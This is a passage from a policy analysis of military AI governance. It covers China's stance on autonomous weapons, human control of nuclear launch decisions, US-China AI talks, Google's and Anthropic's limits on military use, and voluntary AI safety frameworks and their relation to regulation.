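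Gerald Mako's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026) reaches much the same conclusion. Mako calls the line "remarkably narrow" and says it leaves out many weapons that China is developing. Mako reads it as allowing any weapon that lacks one of the traits, as long as human involvement is "appropriate." This slightly overstates what the working paper allows, since the paper sets stricter conditions for acceptable weapons and its list of traits is explicitly not exhaustive. In practice the difference is small, because each government would apply those conditions to itself.

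Chinese diplomats dispute that the definition is narrow. *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes an interview study in which researchers called the threshold "extremely high". The Chinese delegates they interviewed replied that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. That concern may be sincere, but it is mainly about what other countries will build.

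China has also shown some flexibility. In September 2026 it joined the consensus in Geneva on a much broader definition, which would probably include the loitering munition because it picks its own target. This commits China to little, since the definition only determines which weapons the talks cover. Still, China could have refused if it had wanted to limit the talks to weapons that don't exist.

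### Positioning, hedging or a preference for UN rules

Many Western and Indian analysts see China's proposals mainly as positioning. *Behind Beijng’s proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from the Indian think tank the Takshashila Institution, says Beijing used the 2021 paper to present itself as a responsible international player. Mako considers the Chinese stance comfortable and almost free of risk. China said in 2024 that it would support a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", which Mako takes to mean after states agree on definitions and scope. China can help decide when that is, because the CCW works by consensus. In 2025, China abstained on the UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

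Alternatively, China may be hedging while it catches up. A country that is behind in a military technology has good reason to want limits on the leader and few limits on itself. China's opposition to "absolute military superiority" fits this motive, since it would restrain whoever is ahead. So does a ban on use that still allows development. China would then be holding out for better terms, in Fearon's sense. If this explanation is right, China should become less interested in limits as it catches up with the United States, or start to prefer limits that preserve its own position.

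China may also sincerely want rules to be made at the UN. It has submitted papers to the CCW for a decade, and before the Review Conference China (2025) called the convention "the most appropriate forum" for discussing autonomous weapons. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reports that Sun Xiaobo, a senior Chinese official, told a UN audience on 8 October 2026 that multilateral arms control should be stronger. This preference would help explain why China has kept away from texts that Washington and its allies wrote elsewhere.

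China's record doesn't fit this preference very well. China endorsed the first REAIM text in 2023, although that summit took place outside the UN. Three weeks after Sun's speech, China abstained on a UN resolution that left autonomous weapons in the CCW, where China says they belong. China seems to prefer a forum in which it has a veto. The United States and Russia prefer the same forum, so China's choice of forum is weak evidence of whether it intends restraint.

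Hedging is probably the best explanation, because it accounts for both China's effort in these talks and its care to keep its options open. It is also compatible with the other two, since a government can enjoy looking responsible, sincerely prefer the UN and still want time to catch up. China's definition hardly changed between 2018 and 2025, while its AI industry and armed forces advanced a great deal. This is the main evidence against hedging, but the definition excludes so little that China would not have needed to change it.

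### China's statement at the 2026 REAIM summit

Li Chijiang, a deputy head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, led China's delegation to the summit in A Coruña in February 2026. According to the ministry's account, reproduced by Geopolitechs, Li called for "human-centered military artificial intelligence" and said weapons should always remain under human control. He urged countries to give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage" and support the UN in setting rules. He also said China would go ahead with "military intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into the armed forces, but would not join an arms race and would "maintain policy transparency".

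Transparency is the only promise that outsiders can check with much confidence, and China's record on it is poor so far. China has joined the 1977 protocol that requires states to review new weapons for legality. Mako writes that China reveals very little about how it conducts these reviews, though he adds that other major powers are secretive too. The promise not to join an arms race is nearly impossible to test, because any government can describe its programme as a response to another country's.

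Li's statement did not explain why China would not sign the summit's declaration. Jin Liang gave several reasons in Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's Communist Party committee. Jin objected to the vague wording, wanted China to have room to catch up, and suspected some clauses of ideological bias.

Jin then named two obstacles that China and the United States share. The first is that military AI involves secrets, so compliance is hard to verify, and each country fears that it would follow the rules while the other cheated. Jin called this a prisoner's dilemma. The second is that the technology changes faster than diplomats can write rules. He thought this left the declaration incomplete, nonbinding and hardly worth signing.

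These arguments don't fit together well. If the declaration was too weak to matter, signing it would not have reduced China's room to develop weapons. The complaint about vague principles is also odd, because Li's own phrases were no more precise. Jin could argue more consistently that vague rules are risky when a rival has more influence over how others interpret them. Like Jin's criticism of American motives, this is a journalist's argument, and Chinese officials may have had other reasons.

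### China in Geneva in November 2026

China took a more helpful position, at least on paper, at the CCW Review Conference. Bot Mutiny, relaying the Guardian, lists it with Iran, Ukraine and many European states among the countries that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. It lists the American allies South Korea, Japan, Britain, France and Germany among those that resisted a binding law. Løvold, describing how the mandate shrank overnight, blames Russia and the United States and does not mention China.

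China risked little by supporting a protocol because other countries were likely to block it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a binding protocol would do China 10 units of harm by limiting weapons it wants, and that speaking in favour earns it 1 unit of goodwill. If China thinks the protocol has a 5% chance, the expected harm is 0.5, so it gains by speaking in favour even if it doesn't want the protocol. If the chance were 60%, the expected harm would be 6, and China would speak in favour only if it valued the protocol for its own sake. Russia had objected from the opening day, so the real situation was much closer to the first case. China could also have stayed out of a finished protocol, which lowers the expected harm further.

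China's position in Geneva therefore shows only that it was willing to be seen supporting a protocol. There would be stronger evidence of its support if Russia and the United States dropped their objections and China still wanted to negotiate. Short of that, other governments could watch whether China asks the expert group in 2028 to recommend a binding protocol, and whether it accepts a ban broader than one based on its five traits.

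### Human control of nuclear weapons

The idea that people should decide on nuclear use is older than modern AI, but governments began to put it in writing in 2022. In June Britain said it would keep human political control of its nuclear weapons whatever AI its strategic systems used. Britain, France and the United States then submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In October the United States used its Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of policy, to make a similar promise to keep a human "in the loop".

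The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to the information behind it. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warning. If software had done Petrov's job, a Soviet leader might have had only a few minutes to decide how to respond to a confident but false warning.

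Washington later dropped this nuclear language from its Political Declaration. Similar language reappeared in the outcome document of the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024. China did not endorse that document (Carnegie Council, *From Principles to Action*, 2024), and Just Security reports that China's main objection was the nuclear language.

On 16 November 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. Both governments announced afterwards that the presidents had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. It was the first time China had joined such a statement with the United States.

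### Why China agreed in Lima and not in Seoul

The Lima sentence is narrower than the Seoul text. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the actions that inform it, so it does not apply to AI in radars, satellites or the software that assesses an attack. This may matter a good deal to China, which, according to the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military, is building the means to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the incoming warheads land. Such a force depends on fast and accurate warning, which is an obvious use for AI.

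China also has a longstanding reason to avoid nuclear commitments in larger groups. It has resisted American attempts to draw it into formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). A clause in a summit document that dozens of states endorse could become the starting point for further demands, whereas a sentence in two presidents' announcements sets up no meetings and gives other countries no say.

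China also got a more valuable promise in return in Lima than in Seoul. Most of the countries that endorsed the Seoul text have no nuclear weapons, so they promised China nothing by doing so. In Lima, the promise came from Biden, whose government has the nuclear forces that worry China most. China also helped write the Lima sentence, whereas the wording it was given in Seoul was one that three Western nuclear powers had already agreed among themselves.

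The difference in wording and China's dislike of larger nuclear talks seem the most convincing of these explanations, though Chinese officials have not confirmed any of them. Xi may also have simply wanted a modest success at his last meeting with Biden. None of these explanations requires China to have changed its mind in the two months between Seoul and Lima, since it could have regarded human control of the launch decision as acceptable all along.

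Other nuclear powers behave similarly. In October 2025 Mexico introduced a UN resolution asking disarmament bodies to urgently address the risks of putting AI into the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The resolution did not create any new talks, but according to Just Security, no state with nuclear weapons supported it. Britain, France and the United States had already publicly promised to keep people in control, and China had affirmed the central part of that promise. These four states were evidently willing to make the promise but did not want states without nuclear weapons to take up the subject. This makes it harder to treat China's refusal in Seoul as a special sign of bad faith. China's lack of support for the resolution also weakens the claim that it prefers the UN for rules of this kind.

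### American and Chinese talks on AI in 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Trump administration restarted the talks at a higher level. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match almost word for word, except that the American text calls the subject "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI. The next exchange was due by the end of November.

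They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued its working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. If an American drone malfunctioned near a Chinese ship, for example, both governments would want to establish quickly that it was not an attack. Unenforceable assurances can work here because neither side gains from an accidental war.

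It is less certain that anybody would answer a call on the new channel. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. Outsiders can eventually learn whether the channel works, so it is easier to check than most promises about AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, while delegates in Geneva were arguing over the CCW mandate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result on American television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI. He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that neither side should launch a major operation without human involvement.

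In one of Bessent's two versions, people must be involved in every military decision, which rules out an autonomous loitering munition or at least requires an operator to approve its target. In the other, people need only be involved in launching major operations, so a general could order an invasion and leave each strike to machines. This version would hardly constrain either country, because no government plans to let software start a war. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Xi had called for keeping AI under human control, which is consistent with both versions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

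On the day they met, Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. Like China in 2024, the United States in 2026 accepted a general principle from its main rival but refused one from a larger group. In Geneva, the American side said that the presidents had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week, but it remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty. Bot Mutiny's account does not say that the Americans offered the presidents' discussion as a reason to do without a treaty. But a government could easily use it that way in the 2028 decision on the legal form of the Geneva instrument.

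Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, where the three leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a date. The meeting was an obvious chance to bring Russia into the pledge on human control, but *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists agreements on subjects from UN reform to fuel supplies, and none on AI. Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

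### The value of a pledge that no one can inspect

The Lima pledge is fairly specific, but outsiders have no direct way to check it. No nuclear power will let a rival examine its launch procedures, since knowing them would help the rival disable them. Neither country had to give anything up to make the pledge, because neither was known to be planning to hand launch decisions to a machine.

There is still some reason to believe China's pledge to keep nuclear launch decisions under human control. Political leaders generally want to keep such an important decision for themselves, and the Chinese Communist Party insists on its control of the armed forces. A government might want an automatic response if it feared that a first strike would kill its leaders, but such a system deters an attack only if the enemy knows about it, so in principle a state that had one would announce it. The Soviet Union,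 however, kept Perimeter secret. This partly automated system, built in the 1980s, was meant to order retaliation if Soviet leaders were dead, but even there the designers left the last step to officers in a bunker.

A rival should believe that Xi wants human control mainly because he has good reasons to want it, and only slightly because he said so. As in Aumann's objection, a government that was quietly automating its forces would make the same promise, since it too would want its rival to keep people in charge.

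A pledge can be useful even when it is weak evidence. Officials and officers who oppose an automated system can quote their own president against it, and in China few arguments carry more weight than Xi's words. Diplomats can use the pledge to ask practical questions, such as how many people must confirm a warning or whether an officer may overrule the software, as Petrov did. Governments could answer such questions without revealing codes or locations. The new dialogue would be a natural place to start to ask them.

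Governments may wrongly treat the pledge as having solved the problem. A president with eight minutes to act on an AI system's assessment controls the decision only formally. If China moves to launch on warning, it will still be keeping its word to Biden, but it will leave less time for human judgement. The United States has long kept missiles ready for launch on warning, so it is poorly placed to complain. Outsiders can partly observe such changes through satellite imagery, military exercises and new radar sites, which are better evidence than another statement.

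The Lima pledge has lasted through a change of government in Washington, while China's leader has stayed the same, and neither side appears to have disowned it. This is weak evidence of commitment, because keeping the pledge required nothing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. If they put Bessent's version in writing, the wording will show whether it covers individual weapons or only the start of a major operation. A joint text that also applied human control to early warning would be more significant, because China refused to accept that in Seoul.

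## Company limits on military use of AI

The American armed forces buy their most advanced AI models from private companies, and a company may refuse to let its software guide weapons even if the government has not ruled out that use. A foreign government looking for signs of American restraint might count such a refusal as a partial substitute for a commitment by the state. Whether it should do so depends on how long the company will keep refusing and how easily the military can get similar software elsewhere.

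### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 Google was developing AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon's Project Maven. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work. Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract, and a few days later, on 7 June, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles.

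Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose main purpose is "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". It gave a general reason, that AI would affect society for many years and a leading company had a responsibility to get it right. Google did not mention the petition or Project Maven in the announcement. It said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

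Peter Asaro, an academic who had helped write a letter urging Google to stop developing military technology, called the weapons pledge "really strong", according to Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*. He thought the surveillance clause left too much room because norms differ around the world. The weapons pledge also had a gap, because a program that picks out vehicles in drone footage can help an officer choose a target even though its main purpose is arguably to sort images. Google might therefore have been able to continue Project Maven without breaking the pledge. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Pichai did not specify how anyone would hold the company to the principles.

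Google gave up some future business when it pledged not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, but the Pentagon could buy from other companies. The pledge set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft, according to *Google revises AI principles lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications*.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the pledge in its 2018 AI principles not to work on weapons. In *Responsible AI*, the company explained that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that the G7 and several democracies had since published frameworks for its safe use. It also cited global competition for leadership in AI, arguing that democracies should lead and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security". Google now promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and to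 assess whether the benefits of each project substantially outweigh its risks. The 2018 principles had included a similar assessment in addition to the weapons ban.

Competition is a real reason to work with the military, but Google did not say why competition made the weapons ban unnecessary. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. That timing does not prove a political motive, since the company also had commercial reasons. The pledge had lasted more than six years, but a foreign government that had relied on it would have had no right to notice or an explanation.

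### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

Anthropic tried to limit how the military used its AI model, Claude, while remaining a military supplier. The fullest account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out mostly undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

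In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its remaining restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January strategy then required such a clause in contracts for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on autonomous warfare by telling the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for it, given what a mistake might do. On surveillance, the company argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because AI makes things possible "that existing law was not written to address".

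These limits offered other countries less assurance than the publicity might suggest. The limit on surveillance protected only Americans. The limit on autonomous warfare was based largely on Claude's abilities at the time, so Anthropic might lift it once its models improved. Neither limit was easy to check, even for Anthropic, which could not see the military's prompts. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

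### The ultimatum and the penalties

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a company from sensitive contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

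The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". That ban would have covered a caterer that supplied both the military and Anthropic. The formal designation, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was narrower and excluded Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems.

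Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred worried business customers contacted the company.

The government did not consistently treat Anthropic as dangerous. On the day the letter arrived, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the Pentagon's case against the company, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model.

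### Two courts and two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings people cannot readily inspect. Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic.

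On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law. The majority found "ample support" for the designation, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. They also concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported more AI regulation.

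This disagreement about motive matters for other suppliers. Lin's account implies that a company that refused quietly might have lost only its contract. The appeals court, however, found that the refusal itself helped to justify the designation, which also stops military contractors from using Claude. CCIA, a technology industry association, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

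At the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, who later formed the majority, suggested that AI's unpredictability was a reason for concern, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic makes a similar argument for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. The concern would also apply to the models that replaced Claude, so the case for singling out Anthropic depends on whether the Pentagon had good reason to distrust the company.

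Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case against the US Department of War (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

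Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's wider boycott, though Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The designation that the appeals court upheld still keeps Claude out of military work.

### What other suppliers accepted

Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government moved against Anthropic. In a leaked memo quoted in Lin's order, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". He was describing a competitor at a bitter moment, so his view is weak evidence of what the deal contained.

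In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. The White House *Fact Sheet* that mentions these agreements does not name the companies or give the terms of the agreements. The January strategy required the "any lawful use" clause, so the eight companies presumably accepted it, perhaps with technical safeguards of their own.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. A staff protest in 2018 had helped change Google's policy, but the brief does not seem to have changed either company's terms.

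The Pentagon replaced Claude fairly quickly. By 10 September, it had moved 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). A day later, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the rest was due to move by October.

### The June memorandum

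Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, requires agencies to stop suppliers, or anyone else, from switching off, weakening or altering, without prior approval, AI that American forces rely on. The military has good reason to want this, because a company that could switch off a targeting system during a battle could endanger soldiers, whatever its motives, and so could a hacker who had broken into the company.

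Anthropic had no such power over the models it had already delivered, so this clause would not have settled the dispute. The memorandum's effect on supplier limits depends on how a company imposes them.

| Method | Anthropic's position in early 2026 | Position after the memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell | Possible, and it offered to help the Pentagon switch supplier | Still possible |
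| Restricting use by contract | It had two restrictions left | Possible only if the Pentagon sets aside its "any lawful use" rule |
| Training a model to refuse tasks | Possible before delivery, though the Pentagon tested each new model | Probably still possible before delivery, but later changes need approval |
| Altering or disabling an installed model | Technically impossible | Agencies must prevent it unless someone has approved it |

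The memorandum also directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the administration's policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). A supplier could therefore lose its contract for repeated resistance even if it never interfered with a system in use. Because the memorandum instructs officials, it will affect companies mainly through the contracts that agencies write. A later president could replace it.

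Observers read the memorandum in opposite ways. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum offers only "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes a "more cautious, custodial stance". Both descriptions are partly right, because the government is tightening its control over AI systems and their suppliers while leaving itself free to use the systems in any lawful way. For example, the White House promises never to use AI for "unlawful surveillance" of Americans, which doesn't address Anthropic's concern that the law permits too much.

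### What the refusal tells a foreign government

Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that it cared about more than revenue. It knew about the threatened penalties two days before it refused, and a company that cared only about revenue would probably have signed. The evidence is not conclusive, because Anthropic may have expected to win in court or to gain customers and recruits who admired its stand. The government's lawyers pointed out that the company's valuation had risen since the dispute began. Lin replied that the rise reflected her order suspending the penalties.

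Anthropic's refusal is very weak evidence of American restraint. Company limits would keep the American military from using AI in autonomous weapons only if every capable supplier refused. If eight other companies could do the work and each independently had an even chance of refusing, the chance that all eight would refuse would be 1 in 256. In practice, their decisions affect one another, and the penalties imposed on Anthropic gave the others a strong reason to accept.

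A supplier with no competitors would have more influence, but its government would also have more reason to overrule it. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows how that might happen. A company's refusal can therefore slow a military down, but is unlikely to stop a determined one for long.

A foreign government can learn more from Washington's response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it thinks there is a 30% chance that the United States intends restraint on autonomous weapons. It also thinks 60% of governments that intend restraint would still insist on "any lawful use", because they don't want a supplier to decide for them, and 90% of those that don't intend restraint would insist on it. Washington's demand then lowers the foreign government's estimate from 30% to about 22% (0.18/0.81). The change is small because a government can want control over a tool without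 planning to use it in a particular way.

The severity of the penalties is harder to interpret. It suggests that the administration was willing to disrupt its own operations rather than accept a limit from a company. But if Lin is right that the penalties were mainly a response to public criticism, they are better evidence of how the administration treats critics than of its plans for weapons.

### Elected governments and unwilling suppliers

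Many people who dislike autonomous weapons would still not want a software company to decide how a country defends itself. Voters cannot remove a company's chief executive as they can a president. According to Stanciuc, Katsas wrote for the majority that it was the job of the president and the secretary of war to weigh the risks on each side. Amodei had also accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

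The practical objection to company limits is that they could make AI unreliable in an emergency. Michael claimed that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing incoming missiles could not wait for a company's approval. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. Still, if only the company can grant exceptions, it would have some say in a crisis, so a fixed rule known in advance would be safer for both sides.

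Defenders of the company reply that declining to sell is different from commanding an army. A manufacturer that thinks its product is unsafe for some purpose can withhold it, and the buyer can go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have left military decisions with the government. This reply is persuasive as long as other suppliers exist, but it would be weaker if only one company had a system able to stop an attack.

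The reply also depends on companies being able to refuse without further punishment. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the appeals court's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If companies come to believe this, their acceptance of "any lawful use" will be weak evidence of whether they think their models are safe enough for weapons.

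The democratic argument also supports legislation more than it supports leaving every choice to the executive. Members of Congress are elected too, and an "any lawful use" clause allows whatever they have not forbidden. The Senate committee's draft on autonomous weapons would settle some of these questions by statute. The European Union's AI Act leaves a similar gap because it excludes defence. Anthropic's terms no longer constrained the Pentagon once it changed supplier, but a law requiring human approval before an AI system attacks people would apply whichever company supplied the software.

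## AI company safety frameworks and the laws that followed

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out what they must do before they train or release a model, whereas Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about what a customer may do with one. Each company writes its own framework and can revise it, but legislators in California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of these documents into legal duties. Frameworks are therefore the best example in the AI field for examining whether voluntary promises lead to binding rules or replace them.

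### How a threshold works

A framework names an ability that would make a model dangerous, describes tests for it, and lists the safeguards the company must have ready if a model might have that ability. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A model crosses one of the policy's thresholds if it could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it.

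In May 2025 Anthropic tested its new model, Claude Opus 4, against this threshold. In one trial, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with access to both Claude and the internet scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

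Some safeguards were meant to prevent misuse. Separate programs called classifiers check questions and answers while the model runs, and block those that would help with such weapons. Other safeguards were meant to prevent theft of the model's weights. For example, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights, so that a thief would need longer to copy them and would be easier to catch.

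This is far more specific than the Pentagon's principles or the Political Declaration. Outsiders can also check part of it, since anyone with an account can try to get past the classifiers. Its weak point is the word "significantly", because Anthropic designs the trials and decides what the results mean.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

AI companies made their first joint promises in July 2023, when seven of them agreed to eight commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. They promised, among other things, to have staff and outsiders attack their models in search of dangers, to protect model weights, and to report publicly on what their models can do. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues. Hungary's moratorium on cluster munitions was similarly meant to last only until states concluded a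 treaty.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point for each question that could be answered yes from documents it had released by the end of 2024. The average score for the 16 companies was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

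These scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. Companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it. Some of the eleven also build few models of their own and may have had little to protect. Wang and colleagues also found, more damagingly, that neither the White House nor the companies had set up any way to monitor the commitments. The researchers could not tell whether companies had changed their behaviour because of their promises or would have done the same anyway.

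The next set of promises, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, was more demanding. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 and to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

Twelve companies had published frameworks by March 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from each of the others would have scored 52%. Most of the frameworks did not quantify the risk the company would accept or say which AI abilities would make it stop development, although the Seoul text had called for something close to both.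 The criteria were stricter than anything the companies had agreed to, so the scores do not measure how many of their promises they kept.

Some lapses were easy for outsiders to see. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google, which had described the first release as experimental, replied that it had kept them, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

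### Restraint as a way to avoid a law

Economists explained why a company might restrain itself to avoid regulation long before these frameworks existed. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, models this as a game in three steps. Firms first choose how far to restrain themselves. Citizens then decide whether a campaign for a law is worth organising. If they organise one, the two sides lobby over how strict the law will be.

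Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would give the public safeguards worth 8 and that campaigning for it would cost 3. If companies voluntarily adopt safeguards worth 5, the law would add only 3, which is no more than the campaign costs. Citizens then have no reason to campaign, and the companies avoid the remaining safeguards. If an accident angers people and makes organising easier, so that a campaign costs only 1, the companies must offer 7 to prevent it. The model therefore predicts that firms will promise more when a law becomes more likely. Maxwell and his colleagues found support for this in data on toxic chemicals. Emissions fell faster in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which suggests that firms there saw a greater threat of regulation.

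In this example the public is no worse off if the companies keep their word, since it gets 5 either way and nobody has to campaign. But if the companies cut their safeguards to 2 once the campaigners have disbanded, the public loses 3 and must start organising again. Whether preemption does harm depends largely on how long the companies keep their promises.

For *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran survey experiments on environmental rules with voters, activists and government officials. They told only some participants that companies had adopted a voluntary programme, then compared how much regulation those participants wanted with how much the others wanted. Fairly modest programmes reduced demand for stricter government rules in all three groups. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

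The experiments are the best evidence that voluntary programmes can reduce public pressure for a law. They probably overstate the effect for AI, because in a real dispute opponents point out the gaps in a voluntary programme, and accidents keep the subject in the news. But they suggest that a pledge by a whole industry deserves more suspicion than one by a single company.

### The fight over SB 1047

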